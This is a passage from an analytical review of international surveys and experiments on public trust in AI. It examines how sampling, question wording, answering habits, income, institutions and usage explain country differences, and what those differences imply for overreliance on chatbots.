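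Interview methods also differed, mostly along income lines. Interviewers met people in person in ten countries: India, Indonesia, Israel, Turkey and all the African and Latin American countries in the survey. They telephoned people in 13 others, including Japan, Canada and all the European countries in the survey. Australians and Americans belonged to panels that researchers had recruited at random, and most could answer on a screen. If people give more agreeable answers in person, the survey would make most of the poorer countries look more positive than they are. The interview method could therefore partly explain both the small gap in Pew's data and the low concern in India.

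Within many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. This pattern does not hold between countries. Awareness rises steeply with income (the correlation with GDP per person was 0.81), but people in rich countries were not more excited. A comparison with the United States is therefore not a sound basis for predicting how Kenyan opinion will change as awareness grows.

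Pew also asked about trust in regulators, rather than trust in AI. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in the survey. In Nigeria only 46% did, below the median of 55%. Faith in national regulation is therefore unlikely to explain why Nigerian panel members were so willing to trust AI.

A newer Pew survey covers 37 countries. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that more than 50,000 people were interviewed between February and June 2026, with medians of 37% mainly concerned and 41% equally concerned and excited. Because the set of countries has changed, the rise from 34% to 37% mainly concerned does not show a trend. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, finds that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, which is closer to the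 Melbourne pattern than the 2025 data were.

In 2026, roughly seven in ten South Koreans or more expected AI to eliminate jobs over the next two decades, although South Korea had been the least concerned country a year earlier. People can expect a technology to eliminate jobs and still look forward to using it, so low overall concern about AI does not mean they expect no harm from it.

### Gallup's 2026 World Poll

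Gallup has added questions about AI to its 2026 World Poll, which will cover more than 140 countries. Its partner in the work is Microsoft, which sells AI products. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presented the first results, for 37 countries, on 22 September. According to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July, and the 37 countries did not yet include India.

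These questions relate much more directly to overreliance than the World Risk Poll's question did. Before finalizing them, Gallup interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom about how they understood drafts. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that people generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and that some South Africans called all of it "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused interviewees, so the final version describes common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and names tools familiar in each country.

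Gallup first asks whether people know of AI, and skips the questions about use and attitudes for those who do not. This avoids collecting opinions from people who have never heard of AI, but it means the results on use and attitudes describe only those who have. *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 96% of adults in Singapore knew of AI tools, against 12% in Malawi. With about 1,000 interviews, Malawi's results on attitudes would rest on about 120 people, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points even for a simple random sample. Those 120 are also likely to be more educated and more often online than other Malawians. Gallup's results on attitudes therefore have some of the same selectivity as an online panel in countries where few people know of AI.

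In one question, respondents said how far they trust AI to provide accurate information. The median share of AI-aware adults with high trust was 36%, and the share exceeded half in only four countries: Israel, Vietnam, China and Nigeria. All but Israel are emerging economies, and China and Nigeria were also near the top in the Melbourne study.

Trust was much lower in the United States, where 45% of daily AI users had high trust in its accuracy, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of those who used it less often and 8% of those who had never used it. Even daily users in the United States reported less trust than AI-aware Nigerians as a whole. This is the best evidence so far that online panels don't explain the whole Melbourne gap, although it would be stronger if it compared Nigerians and Americans with the same level of education and AI use.

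Gallup's senior scientist on the study cautioned in an interview for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) that trust in accuracy is only one dimension of trust, separate from beliefs about safety, fairness or privacy. It is probably the most useful dimension for understanding overreliance, though it is still an attitude rather than a behavior.

The results on emotions are less clear. Gallup originally tried asking whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried, but many participants rejected the choice. One Indian woman described herself as "70% hopeful and 30% worried". The final questionnaire therefore asks about each feeling in a separate yes-or-no question. In 34 of the 37 countries, more people reported positive feelings than negative ones. The exceptions were the United States, Palestine and Egypt. Gillespie and colleagues had singled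 out Egypt as one of six countries with consistently high trust, use and optimism. The Gallup scientist suggested that high general stress may affect how people react to AI.

Worry was most common in the United States (74%), followed by the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", because these countries also use AI a lot. The label may be premature, because the first results do not include Germany or France, and in Pew's 2025 survey only 29% of Germans were mainly concerned.

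### Wording, timing and translation

Kenya shows how much the choice of question can matter. In 2021, 57% of Kenyans expected AI mostly to harm people in their country. In 2026, 87% reported positive emotions about AI, among the highest shares in the Gallup study, according to Begeek. Both figures could be right without anyone having changed their mind. The first covers all adults, while the second covers only those aware of AI. Respondents in 2026 could also report both curiosity and fear, and someone who is curious about AI may still expect it to do harm. Kenyans may well have warmed to AI after trying chatbots, but these two figures can't establish that.

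Offering a middle answer also changes results a great deal. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares recent American surveys. In Pew's latest, 37% chose the middle option and only 9% were mainly excited. Every survey in the comparison still found more negative than positive views, so wording changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

The same effect may explain much of the apparent change in Japan, where 62% told the World Risk Poll in 2021 that AI would mostly help, but only 16% told Pew in 2025 that they were mainly excited. The World Risk Poll had offered a choice between help and harm, whereas 55% of Japanese respondents to Pew chose "equally concerned and excited". If people in some countries are more likely to choose a middle option than people in others, the ranking of countries will depend on whether a question offers one.

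Answers also depend on who is supposed to benefit. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that majorities of AI-aware adults in 25 of Gallup's 37 countries expected AI to improve their own daily lives, but majorities expected a positive effect on their country in only 18. The World Risk Poll asked only about the country. In Gallup's test interviews, some participants were likewise relaxed about their own prospects but worried about other people's jobs.

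Translation is another difficulty. Translating a questionnaire back into English, as the Melbourne team did, catches words with the wrong meaning better than words with the wrong strength. If the phrase for "somewhat willing" sounds weaker in one language, more people answering in that language will choose it. The Melbourne percentages are sensitive to this because they count everyone from "somewhat willing" upwards.

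### Habits of answering

People also differ in how they use rating scales. Some tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes (acquiescence), and some prefer the ends of a scale to the middle. If either habit is more common in one country than another, measured trust can differ between the two even when attitudes are the same.

In each of two hypothetical countries, 40% of people are willing to trust AI and the average trust score is 4.0 out of 7. In one country, however, a fifth of respondents, drawn evenly from the whole population, answer 6 to every question whatever they think. That country's measured average rises to 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4, and its share "willing to trust" rises to 0.8 × 40 + 20 = 52%. The difference of 12 percentage points comes entirely from how people answer the survey, and it is two-thirds as large as the Melbourne gap between emerging and advanced economies.

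A preference for extreme answers raises the average where most people lean towards trust and lowers it where most lean against. It could therefore exaggerate the difference between India and Finland without creating it. It would change the percentage of people above the middle of the scale only if it also moved people who would otherwise have chosen the middle.

The polls differ in how exposed they are to these habits. The Melbourne trust score averages seven ratings of willingness, so a person who tends to agree will score high on all of them. Pew's question forces a choice between concern and excitement, so respondents cannot agree with everything. India's unremarkable level of excitement in the Pew survey is consistent with acquiescence having inflated its Melbourne score, but also with the effect of adding people who are offline or unfamiliar with AI. The published results cannot separate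 these explanations. In Gallup's list of emotions, a habit of saying yes would raise both the positive and the negative answers, so comparing the two removes some of the distortion. The question about accuracy does not allow such a comparison.

Researchers can test whether a scale works the same way in different countries. The usual method models each answer as

answer = baseline for the question + (sensitivity × the person's trust) + error

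Comparing national averages is justified only if each question has the same baseline and sensitivity in every country. Suppose Indians and Finns with equal trust gave the same answers to six of the seven questions, but Indians gave higher answers to the one about sharing personal data. The test would detect the different baseline for that question. But if a habit of agreeing raised all seven answers equally in one country, the test could not distinguish that habit from higher trust.

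To detect people who agree with every statement, a survey needs some statements that express distrust, such as "I would not act on an AI system's answer without checking it", so that these people contradict themselves. Researchers can also describe the same imaginary person to everyone, for example a man who follows a chatbot's medical advice but checks it with a pharmacist, and ask how much he trusts AI. If Indians rate him 6 and Finns rate him 4, the two groups are using the scale differently, and researchers can correct people's ratings of themselves accordingly.

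## Why stated trust differs between countries

Sampling and answering habits probably explain only part of the gap in stated trust. Trust in AI's accuracy was also far higher in Nigeria than in the United States in Gallup's 2026 interviews, which did not rely on online panels. The reasons for such differences matter as much as their size. If Nigerians trust AI because it has answered their questions well, that experience helps predict the next answer, whereas people who trust AI because they like the companies that make it could easily be wrong about a particular answer.

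### Rich countries and rich people

People in richer countries tend to expect less good from AI. The Economics Observatory, a British economics website, plotted Ipsos survey answers against gross domestic product per person, adjusted for local prices. In every country below $36,000, about the level of Malaysia or Chile, respondents expected more benefits than drawbacks. The most cautious countries, including the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands, were all richer than that. Singapore, however, was both rich and strongly optimistic. Average trust in the Melbourne survey is also lower in richer countries. But the pattern depends on the question, since the 2021 World Risk Poll found slightly more pessimism in poorer countries.

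Although trust in AI is higher in poorer countries, Gillespie and colleagues found in the Melbourne data that individuals with high household incomes were twice as likely to trust AI as those with low incomes. University graduates also trusted it more than non-graduates. People with high incomes were more confident in their ability to use AI (80% against 44%) and more likely to think existing AI regulation is sufficient (69% against 28%).

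Statisticians call it the ecological fallacy to draw conclusions about individuals from the averages of groups. An equation shows why the inference fails:

trust = constant + b × (person's income − country's average income) + c × country's average income

Here *b* compares richer and poorer people in the same country, while *c* compares richer and poorer countries. A chart of national averages estimates only *c*, and *b* can have the opposite sign. In this invented example, half of the people in each country are high earners.

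| | Low earners who trust AI | High earners who trust AI | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer country | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Richer country | 30% | 50% | 40% |

People in the richer country are 20 points less trusting of AI than people in the poorer one, although high earners in both countries are 20 points more trusting than low earners. Something other than personal income, such as politics or news coverage, must be lowering trust among people in the richer country.

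The Melbourne income figures pool all 47 countries, but where high earners live probably doesn't explain the doubling between low and high earners. Even if every high earner lived in an emerging economy and every low earner in an advanced one, and income made no difference within countries, the two groups would average 57% and 39%, a ratio of only about one and a half.

The link between education and trust similarly reverses within rich countries. In *Understanding Trust in AI as an Information Source*, Hazra and Serra-Garcia (2025) ran an experiment with more than 2,900 people in 11 countries to measure their trust in a language model's answers to policy-relevant questions. Trust was significantly lower in high-income countries than in low- and middle-income ones, especially among people with less education and those with right-leaning views. Rich countries have more educated populations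 and less trust, but within them less educated people are particularly distrustful.

A chart of national incomes is a poor guide to which users are at risk of overreliance. The most trusting people in the Melbourne survey were young, educated and well paid, and such people probably also have the best access to doctors, lawyers and other ways of checking an answer. The chart also doesn't show that trust will fall as a country grows richer, because it doesn't follow the same countries over time.

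### Benefits where experts are scarce

In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), Gillespie says people in emerging economies trust and use AI more because of its "greater relative benefits and opportunities" and its growing role in economic development. Respondents there did report more benefits from AI (82% against 65% in advanced economies). One version of this idea is that AI is more useful where experts are hard to reach. For example, a chatbot that gives decent medical advice is worth more to someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor than to someone with a clinic across the road.

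None of these surveys measured the supply of doctors or teachers, so the evidence is indirect. For example, *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) surveyed 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries and worked with AI or had an educational interest in it. Of the 111 who lived in Africa, 76 (68%) trusted AI systems used by a local doctor or a national hospital, compared with 16 (35%) of the 46 who worked outside Africa.

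Both groups grew up in Africa, so upbringing is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Better access to human doctors abroad could explain it. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that people abroad may be more aware of racial bias in medicine, and that those at home may have been thinking of a doctor they knew. People who emigrate also differ from people who stay, which could affect their trust.

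Differences in trust between richer and poorer people suggest that scarce access to experts isn't the main cause. Poorer people usually have the worst access, so they should be the most trusting group within a country, but the Melbourne data suggest they are the least trusting. They may have had less chance to benefit from AI so far, since 60% of low earners reported positive outcomes from it, compared with 80% of high earners. Expected benefits don't fully explain the differences between countries either. Colombians and Egyptians expected the same benefit from AI, but Egyptians trusted it much more.

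A shortage of experts would make much reliance on AI reasonable, without making AI more accurate. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice on 70% of medical questions, a specialist on 90% and an untrained person on 40%. An untrained person who can't reach the specialist does better by following the chatbot, if all errors are equally harmful. But if they believe the chatbot is right 90% of the time, they are still mistaken and may skip a worthwhile trip to the clinic.

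### Confidence in institutions and technology companies

Gillespie and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all their respondents, predicting trust from four groups of beliefs. The strongest predictor was what they call the institutional pathway, which combines the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence in governments, companies, universities and health organisations to develop and use AI in the public's interest. With the other three predictors held constant, a difference of one standard deviation in this predictor went with a difference of 0.62 standard deviations in trust. The corresponding figures were 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for AI literacy and −0.08 for perceived risks.

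For a predictor to explain a gap between countries, it needs a large coefficient and must also differ between those countries:

part of the gap explained ≈ coefficient × difference in the predictor's average

Worry about risks can explain very little of the difference in trust between countries. Even if one country were a standard deviation more worried than another, the model would predict a difference in trust of only 0.08 standard deviations.

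The four predictors together account for 79% of the variation in trust, which is very high for a survey of attitudes. One likely reason is that the predictors overlap with trust itself. Someone who is confident that technology companies will use AI in the public's interest already trusts AI in a sense. Respondents who tend to give high ratings on every question would also strengthen the correlation. The data would fit equally well if trust influenced the predictors, for example if people who enjoy using ChatGPT came to think well of the company behind it. Gillespie and colleagues call the predictors "drivers" but caution that their models do not establish causes.

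Comparing confidence in particular institutions is a more direct test. The table shows the share of respondents who were confident that each institution would develop and use AI in the public's interest.

| | Moderate or high confidence, emerging | Moderate or high confidence, advanced | High confidence, emerging | High confidence, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 88% | 85% | 58% | 50% |
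| Healthcare institutions | 80% | 78% | 47% | 41% |
| Government | 65% | 58% | 39% | 26% |
| Commercial organisations | 75% | 60% | 39% | 23% |
| Big technology companies | 84% | 64% | 55% | 30% |

More people in emerging economies report high confidence in institutions, but the gap is 25 points for technology companies and only 6 for healthcare institutions. If people in emerging economies gave more generous answers to everything, the gap should be about the same for every institution. The uneven gap is good evidence of a real difference in attitude, at least among people on survey panels, and that difference concerns companies much more than public bodies.

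Individual countries mostly fit the pattern too. In Norway and Singapore, two advanced economies with unusually high trust in AI, most people were confident in the government's use of it. In Colombia, where trust is middling for an emerging economy, at least half were not confident. Nigeria fits only if confidence in companies matters more than confidence in the state. Over 90% of its respondents had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, but in Pew's 2025 survey fewer than half of Nigerians trusted their country to regulate AI.

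Two other studies connect trust in AI with trust in whoever supplies the information. Hazra and Serra-Garcia compared their results with the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. The pattern of trust in the language model closely resembled that of trust in traditional information sources, but differed from that of people's general trust in one another. Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* (2026) summarises a study of twelve countries in which trust in AI was closely related to trust in the companies that develop and deploy it.

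Political systems may also affect trust. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared the Melbourne survey's national averages with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. Each additional point on the index was associated with 0.18 points less trust on the survey's seven-point scale, and the index alone accounted for 47% of the variation in trust between countries. Trust was higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, but controlling for the index reduced that gap by 35–40%. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque decisions by the authorities may object less to opaque decisions by machines.

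The result for trust is fragile, however. Adjusting also for average income, age, sex, education and AI literacy cut the coefficient by three-quarters, to 0.04, and it was no longer statistically significant. The difference between emerging and advanced economies also became small or insignificant. These factors may explain the gap, but 47 countries are too few to separate so many overlapping influences. The literacy scores also come mostly from people's ratings of themselves, so part of their apparent effect may reflect a shared habit of giving high ratings.

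So far, higher confidence in institutions has accompanied higher trust in AI. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, call this the stewardship pathway, in which people welcome AI because they expect legitimate institutions to manage it well. They contrast it with a substitution pathway, in which people welcome AI as an alternative to officials or experts they distrust. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) presents evidence for substitution where people have little trust in one another. The two pathways can coexist. A Nigerian who expects a bribe-seeking clerk to mislead them may prefer to ask a chatbot because they trust the foreign company behind it more than the local office.

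Either pathway would be a weak reason to believe a particular answer from a chatbot. Good regulators and honest companies may protect people's data and remove dangerous faults, but even an honest company's chatbot can get a drug dose wrong. Substituting a chatbot for a distrusted clerk makes sense if the chatbot is more reliable, but distrust of the clerk doesn't show that it is. Much the same companies serve New Zealand and Nigeria, yet 46% of people in New Zealand had at least moderate confidence in them, compared with over 90% in Nigeria. Unless the companies behave differently in the two countries, people in at least one country are misjudging them.

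### Age and frequency of use

Emerging economies mostly have younger populations, and younger people are less worried about AI. In every country in Pew's 2025 survey, people aged 50 and over were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI than people aged 18–34, according to the Economics Observatory. In the United Kingdom, 46% of the older group and 31% of the younger group were mainly concerned, compared with 59% and 18% in Greece.

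But age can explain only a modest difference between countries. If people aged 50 and over made up half of the adults in one country and a quarter in another, and everyone under 50 answered as the youngest group does, the British figures would put concern about 4 points higher in the older country (a quarter of the 15-point difference). The Greek figures would put it about 10 points higher. The Melbourne gap also remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. Age by itself would not make trust reasonable or mistaken, although young people may have had more experience with chatbots and less with doctors and banks.

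How often people use AI is a more promising explanation. In the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), use of language models was the strongest predictor of trust in the information they produce. In the Melbourne survey, 80% of respondents in emerging economies used AI at least every few months, compared with 58% in advanced ones.

We can roughly estimate how much of the gap this could explain by combining Gallup's American figures with employees' reports of their AI use at work from the Melbourne survey. In Gallup's figures, high trust in AI's accuracy ranged from 8% among people who had never used AI to 45% among daily users.

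| Use of AI at work | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 24% | 12% |
| Weekly | 18% | 12% |
| Less often | 43% | 41% |
| Never | 15% | 35% |

Differences in how often employees use AI could explain a substantial part of the trust gap between emerging and advanced economies, but probably not most of it. If people everywhere trusted AI as much as Americans who use it equally often, 23% of employees in emerging economies would have high trust, compared with 17% in advanced ones. That difference of about 6 points is smaller than the 18-point gap in the Melbourne data, though the comparison is loose because "high trust" is a stricter standard than being willing to trust AI at work.

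Frequent use explains trust less well across whole populations. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) reports that the share of a country's people who use AI rises with GDP per person. Anthropic (2025) also found that use of its chatbot, Claude, is higher per person in richer countries. Although the Melbourne survey's respondents in emerging economies used AI more than respondents elsewhere, the populations of those economies probably used it less than the populations of richer countries. Explanations based on frequent use therefore apply to the connected minority who fill in online surveys.

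People who trust a tool are also more likely to keep using it, so frequent use could be a result of trust as well as a cause. Frequent users can still be critical of AI. In a survey of 1,864 people aged 18–35 in ten African and South Asian countries and the United Kingdom, daily users worried more than others about who owns their data and about the power of AI companies. Stuff (2026), a South African technology site, republished the researchers' own article on the results.

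Trust that comes from using AI is the most justified kind, as long as users can tell when the AI is wrong. A bilingual shopkeeper who checks a hundred translations learns a lot about how well the tool translates, but someone who asks many legal questions without having a lawyer check the answers learns mainly that they sound convincing.

### Jobs, growth and news coverage

People in poorer countries may trust AI more because they expect it to create opportunities rather than destroy jobs. The Economics Observatory describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, in which those in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic impact. The study offers three possible explanations, all hard to test. People in poorer countries may hope that AI will modernise their industries and make up for a shortage of skills. Workers in richer countries may know more about the dangers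 of information technology. And generative AI can do many of the service jobs that are more common in rich countries.

The survey of young adults supports the first explanation, with reservations. Nearly 80% of participants expected AI to improve education and learning, and half expected it to improve their job prospects within five years. But only 14% earned any income directly from AI tools, and between 32% and 50% in each country worried about its effect on their future income. The survey can't represent young people in general, because it averaged about 170 participants per country and two-thirds of them used AI every day. The researchers nevertheless report that most participants dismissed the idea that AI would let their countries skip the usual stages of development.

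Such hopes could be entirely justified without being much evidence that AI is accurate. A student in Uganda may be right that AI will widen her choice of careers but wrong to trust its grammar in Luganda, the country's most widely spoken indigenous language. One Ugandan respondent complained that AI "barely knows the spellings" of Luganda. Stuff quotes a similar complaint about Shona, which about 14 million people speak, mainly in southern Africa. These respondents had adjusted their trust to a particular use, which a single question about AI's future impact would not capture.

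News coverage is a popular explanation, but there is very little cross-national evidence for it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and treated media narratives as one of the influences on them. Only about eight studies (3.2%) analysed news media, and 10.4% compared several countries. More than a quarter dealt with the United States. It is plausible that Chinese and Gulf media present AI as a route to national strength while European media focus on ethics and rights. To test whether coverage affects trust, researchers would need to measure coverage in many countries and check whether trust changes after coverage does.

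If coverage does affect trust, it could lead either group to misjudge AI. Readers learn something about AI's accuracy from reports of invented court cases or faulty diagnoses, and people who never see such reports may trust AI too much. But a reader who has seen mostly stories about mass unemployment may distrust a translation tool that works well.

### Willingness to delegate in 35 countries

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) studies people's willingness to hand social roles to AI, and can test several personal characteristics at once. It uses answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries to an online survey in July and August 2023. Participants said how far they agreed with four statements, such as "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor". The researchers counted anyone who somewhat or strongly agreed as willing.

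| Role for AI | Average willing | Lowest and highest country | Predicted willingness: low trust in online information | Predicted willingness: high trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 76% | 51% and 89% | 82% | 91% |
| Mental-health adviser | 61% | 33% and 86% | 57% | 77% |
| Teacher for one's child | 50% | 25% and 77% | 38% | 62% |
| Doctor | 45% | 26% and 71% | 30% | 55% |

The last two columns show a model's predictions for people whose trust of online information is one standard deviation below and above the average. This trust was the strongest personal predictor of willingness for every role. For the doctor, each extra standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of being willing by 1.66. Optimism about one's own future had a smaller effect, and loneliness and anxiety had little or no effect. Women were less willing than men in every role. For the doctor, the predicted share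 was 35% for women and 49% for men.

The paper describes its scale for trust in online information inconsistently. The scale runs from 1 ("completely distrust") to 5 ("completely trust"), but the paper also states that higher scores mean less trust. The reported finding makes sense only if the second description is a mistake or the researchers reversed the scores before the analysis. The high figure for companions also needs careful interpretation, because that statement was about a companion "to support me in day-to-day tasks", and many people probably pictured an assistant rather than a friend.

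Adding personal characteristics to the model reduced the variation between countries by only 28%. For men with average scores on every measure, predicted willingness still differed by nearly 30 percentage points between the highest and lowest countries. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China were towards the top, while France, Sweden and the United Kingdom were towards the bottom. This ranking broadly resembles Melbourne's, though it comes from a different survey with different questions.

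Yankouskaya and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the remaining difference between countries: shortages of professionals, trust in institutions, the stigma of seeking mental-health care, national stories about progress and the strictness of social norms. They tested none of these because the model included no information about the countries themselves. It also left out education and employment, so some of the 30 points may reflect differences in who answered in each country.

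A single underlying tendency to delegate fitted all four answers well, which does not fit easily with an explanation based on shortages. If people wanted AI doctors mainly because human doctors were scarce, their willingness to use an AI doctor should be fairly separate from their willingness to use an AI companion. The tendency could be a general openness to AI, or it could be a habit of agreeing, since all four statements were worded in AI's favour.

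### Values and the meaning of trust

Broad cultural labels have not explained differences in trust well. Kiss and Rosa-García tested whether a society's individualism or collectivism affected the link between democracy and attitudes to AI, and found little sign that it did. Data on culture were missing for some of the 47 countries, so the test was limited.

Flanders and Nungsari analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries. Respondents judged whether AI was good or bad for humanity, which is a broader question than whether they would rely on it. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI across the whole sample and one of the strongest in every country. The researchers then sorted people into eleven groups by their other values and social position, leaving out their views on AI. The share with a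 favourable view ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across these groups.

Because the range is so narrow, knowing someone's group helps very little in predicting their opinion. For a yes-or-no outcome, the groups can account for at most the square of half the range (0.0655² ≈ 0.004) out of a total variance of about 0.25, which is less than 2%. Secular thinking also went with a more favourable view of AI in one group and, less certainly, with a less favourable one in another. Among three clusters of countries, the religious and traditional one had the most favourable average view, even though its optimism about science was not especially high.

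Optimism about science makes high trust in AI reasonable only up to a point. Science and technology have a strong record, and AI has improved quickly, so it is sensible to expect new systems to be useful. But people can't tell from the record of vaccines or mobile phones whether a chatbot knows the side effects of a particular medicine.

People may also mean different things by trust. Amugongo and colleagues asked their 157 African respondents to describe trust in their own words. Many mentioned reliability and consistency, but they often combined these with honesty, goodwill and loyalty. One man described trust as "reciprocity, a two-way relation". Another respondent wrote that people trust those who have their best interests at heart. This fits a strand of African philosophy that treats trust as a relationship with obligations on both sides. In this view, one can trust someone to try their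 best without being certain of their ability.

Research on automation usually defines trust quite differently, in terms of dependence on a system's performance. Translation can widen the difference. Amugongo and colleagues cite earlier work on translations of "trust" into Yoruba and Tswana, which are widely spoken in West and southern Africa respectively. The Yoruba word is closer to dependability, and the Tswana word to an expectation that others will behave responsibly. Two people could therefore give the same score in a survey while one is judging the software's accuracy and the other its makers' intentions.

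These respondents do not represent Africans in general. Nine in ten had degrees, most had links to two workshops on trust and AI, and the questionnaire was in English. Three-quarters agreed that AI would benefit everyone in society, but respondents trusted it less when it used personal data, for example in banking, hiring or policing. More educated respondents were more likely to see reasons to worry about AI, although one might expect the opposite from the Melbourne survey, in which graduates were more trusting.

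If some people in high-trust countries are thinking of AI's goodwill when they say they trust it, their scores are a poor guide to overreliance. A patient can be sure that a nurse means well and still ask her to read the label again. But believing that a chatbot means well could just as easily discourage checking, especially if it speaks warmly and seems to care about the user.

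## Experiments comparing reliance on AI advice across countries

Researchers can test whether people in countries with high trust in AI also follow its advice more by giving people in several countries the same advice and recording how much they follow it. The few who have done this mostly found small differences between countries, which don't consistently match the ranking of countries by trust.

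### Drone missions in India and the OECD

In *From OECD to India*, Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) compared 302 people in India with 351 in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Nearly three-quarters of the OECD group were in Europe, and most of the rest were in North America.

In an online simulation, participants operated drones that either rescued people or defended against terrorists. They made eight decisions, four with advice from an AI expert and four with advice from a human one. For each decision, they had three options and 30 seconds to choose. In the rescue missions, one option would save the most lives on average, while another offered the best chance of saving at least one person. For example, a 50% chance of saving ten people saves more on average than a 90% chance of saving three, but it is more likely to save nobody. The experts recommended these two kinds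 of option equally often and never recommended a clearly worse one.

Agrawal and colleagues recorded whether each choice matched the expert's advice. This measures actual behaviour rather than hypothetical choices, but not overreliance, because none of the advice was wrong.

After the missions, participants rated their *capacity trust* in each expert (how reliable and capable the expert was) and their *moral trust* (how sincere and ethical). The table shows the average ratings implied by the study's regression, before adjusting for differences between the two groups.

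| | AI expert | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust, India | 5.22 | 5.46 |
| Capacity trust, OECD | 5.66 | 5.14 |
| Moral trust, India | 4.99 | 5.64 |
| Moral trust, OECD | 4.35 | 4.98 |

Indians considered the human expert more capable than the AI expert, while OECD participants considered the AI more capable. The effects were small, with a participant's group accounting for about 3% of the variation in capacity trust in the AI and less than 1% of the variation in overall trust in it. Agrawal and colleagues' description of their charts differs from these estimates in saying that Indians saw the two experts as equally capable and placed less moral trust in both than OECD participants did.

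India's high score in the Melbourne survey would suggest the opposite result for capacity trust in the AI. The difference may be because the survey asked about AI in the abstract, whereas these participants had just worked with a particular system. Agrawal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Indians saw only a picture of Pepper, a service robot, and rated it higher on trust, reliability and expertise than Americans and Germans did. Response habits are also less likely to distort the comparison between experts. A tendency to give high ratings would raise an Indian participant's scores for both experts, so it could not explain the human's higher score.

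Choices matched the advice about equally often in the two groups, 54% of the time in the OECD group and 53% in India, according to regression estimates averaged over the scenarios and the stages of the game. Whether the expert was an AI or a human made almost no difference in either group. Participants made roughly 1,400 decisions with AI advice in the OECD group and 1,150 in India. If those decisions were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about four percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a gap of a few points but probably not a large one.

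The experiment may have been poorly suited to detecting a gap, however, because the advice may have had little influence on anyone. Participants gave no answer before they saw the advice, so some choices matched it by coincidence. Someone who ignored the advice and always picked one of the two stronger options would have matched it half the time. If everyone chose this way when not following the advice, a match rate of 54% would mean that they followed it on only 8% of decisions. The true figure is probably higher, because some participants will have chosen the third option.

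The groups differed in more than nationality. Agrawal and colleagues recruited the Indian and OECD participants through different crowdwork websites. The Indian participants were about ten years older on average, 81% of them had studied mathematics (against 36% in the OECD group), and only 24% were women (against 58%). Adjusting for these and other characteristics widened the difference in capacity trust in the AI from 0.44 to 0.62 points. Agrawal and colleagues did not make this adjustment in their regressions for reliance.

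The groups differed most in how they assigned responsibility. On a seven-point scale, Indian participants held the AI 1.9 points more responsible for the outcome than OECD participants did, and they also held its programmers and sellers more responsible. The two groups felt equally responsible themselves, so there is no sign that the Indian participants were shifting their own responsibility onto the AI. If they had been, they might have felt less need to check it.

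### Writing with AI suggestions

Another experiment did find more reliance in India. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) compared Indians and Americans who wrote short essays with AI suggestions. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Indians also edited the suggestions in more of their tasks (63.5% versus 59.4%), so participants often changed text they had accepted. The experiment measured actual acceptance in a lower-income country and a rich one, but a suggested phrase in an essay is rarely right or wrong, so it is hard to tell whether accepting one was overreliance.

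The same is true of emails. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked full-time employees in Japan and the United States to write three emails to a supervisor, such as a request for leave at short notice. The employees wrote the first without AI. For each of the other two, they could click a button to get an AI draft, then edit or ignore it. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and full of apologies.

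Japanese participants were much more likely to ask for drafts, with 86 of 89 (96.6%) generating both, compared with 89 of 139 Americans (64.0%). Some of the Americans who declined said they wanted to write what they really felt or did not trust AI with delicate matters. But among people who generated both drafts, Americans kept slightly more of the AI's text. AI wording made up about 94% of their final emails, compared with 90% for the Japanese with the indirect draft and 87% with the direct one.

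Which country relied more on AI depends on whether the comparison includes the Americans who declined to use it. If everyone who skipped a draft is counted as having used no AI text, the average share of AI text falls to about 60% for Americans and 86% for the Japanese, although this slightly understates AI use among people who generated one draft.

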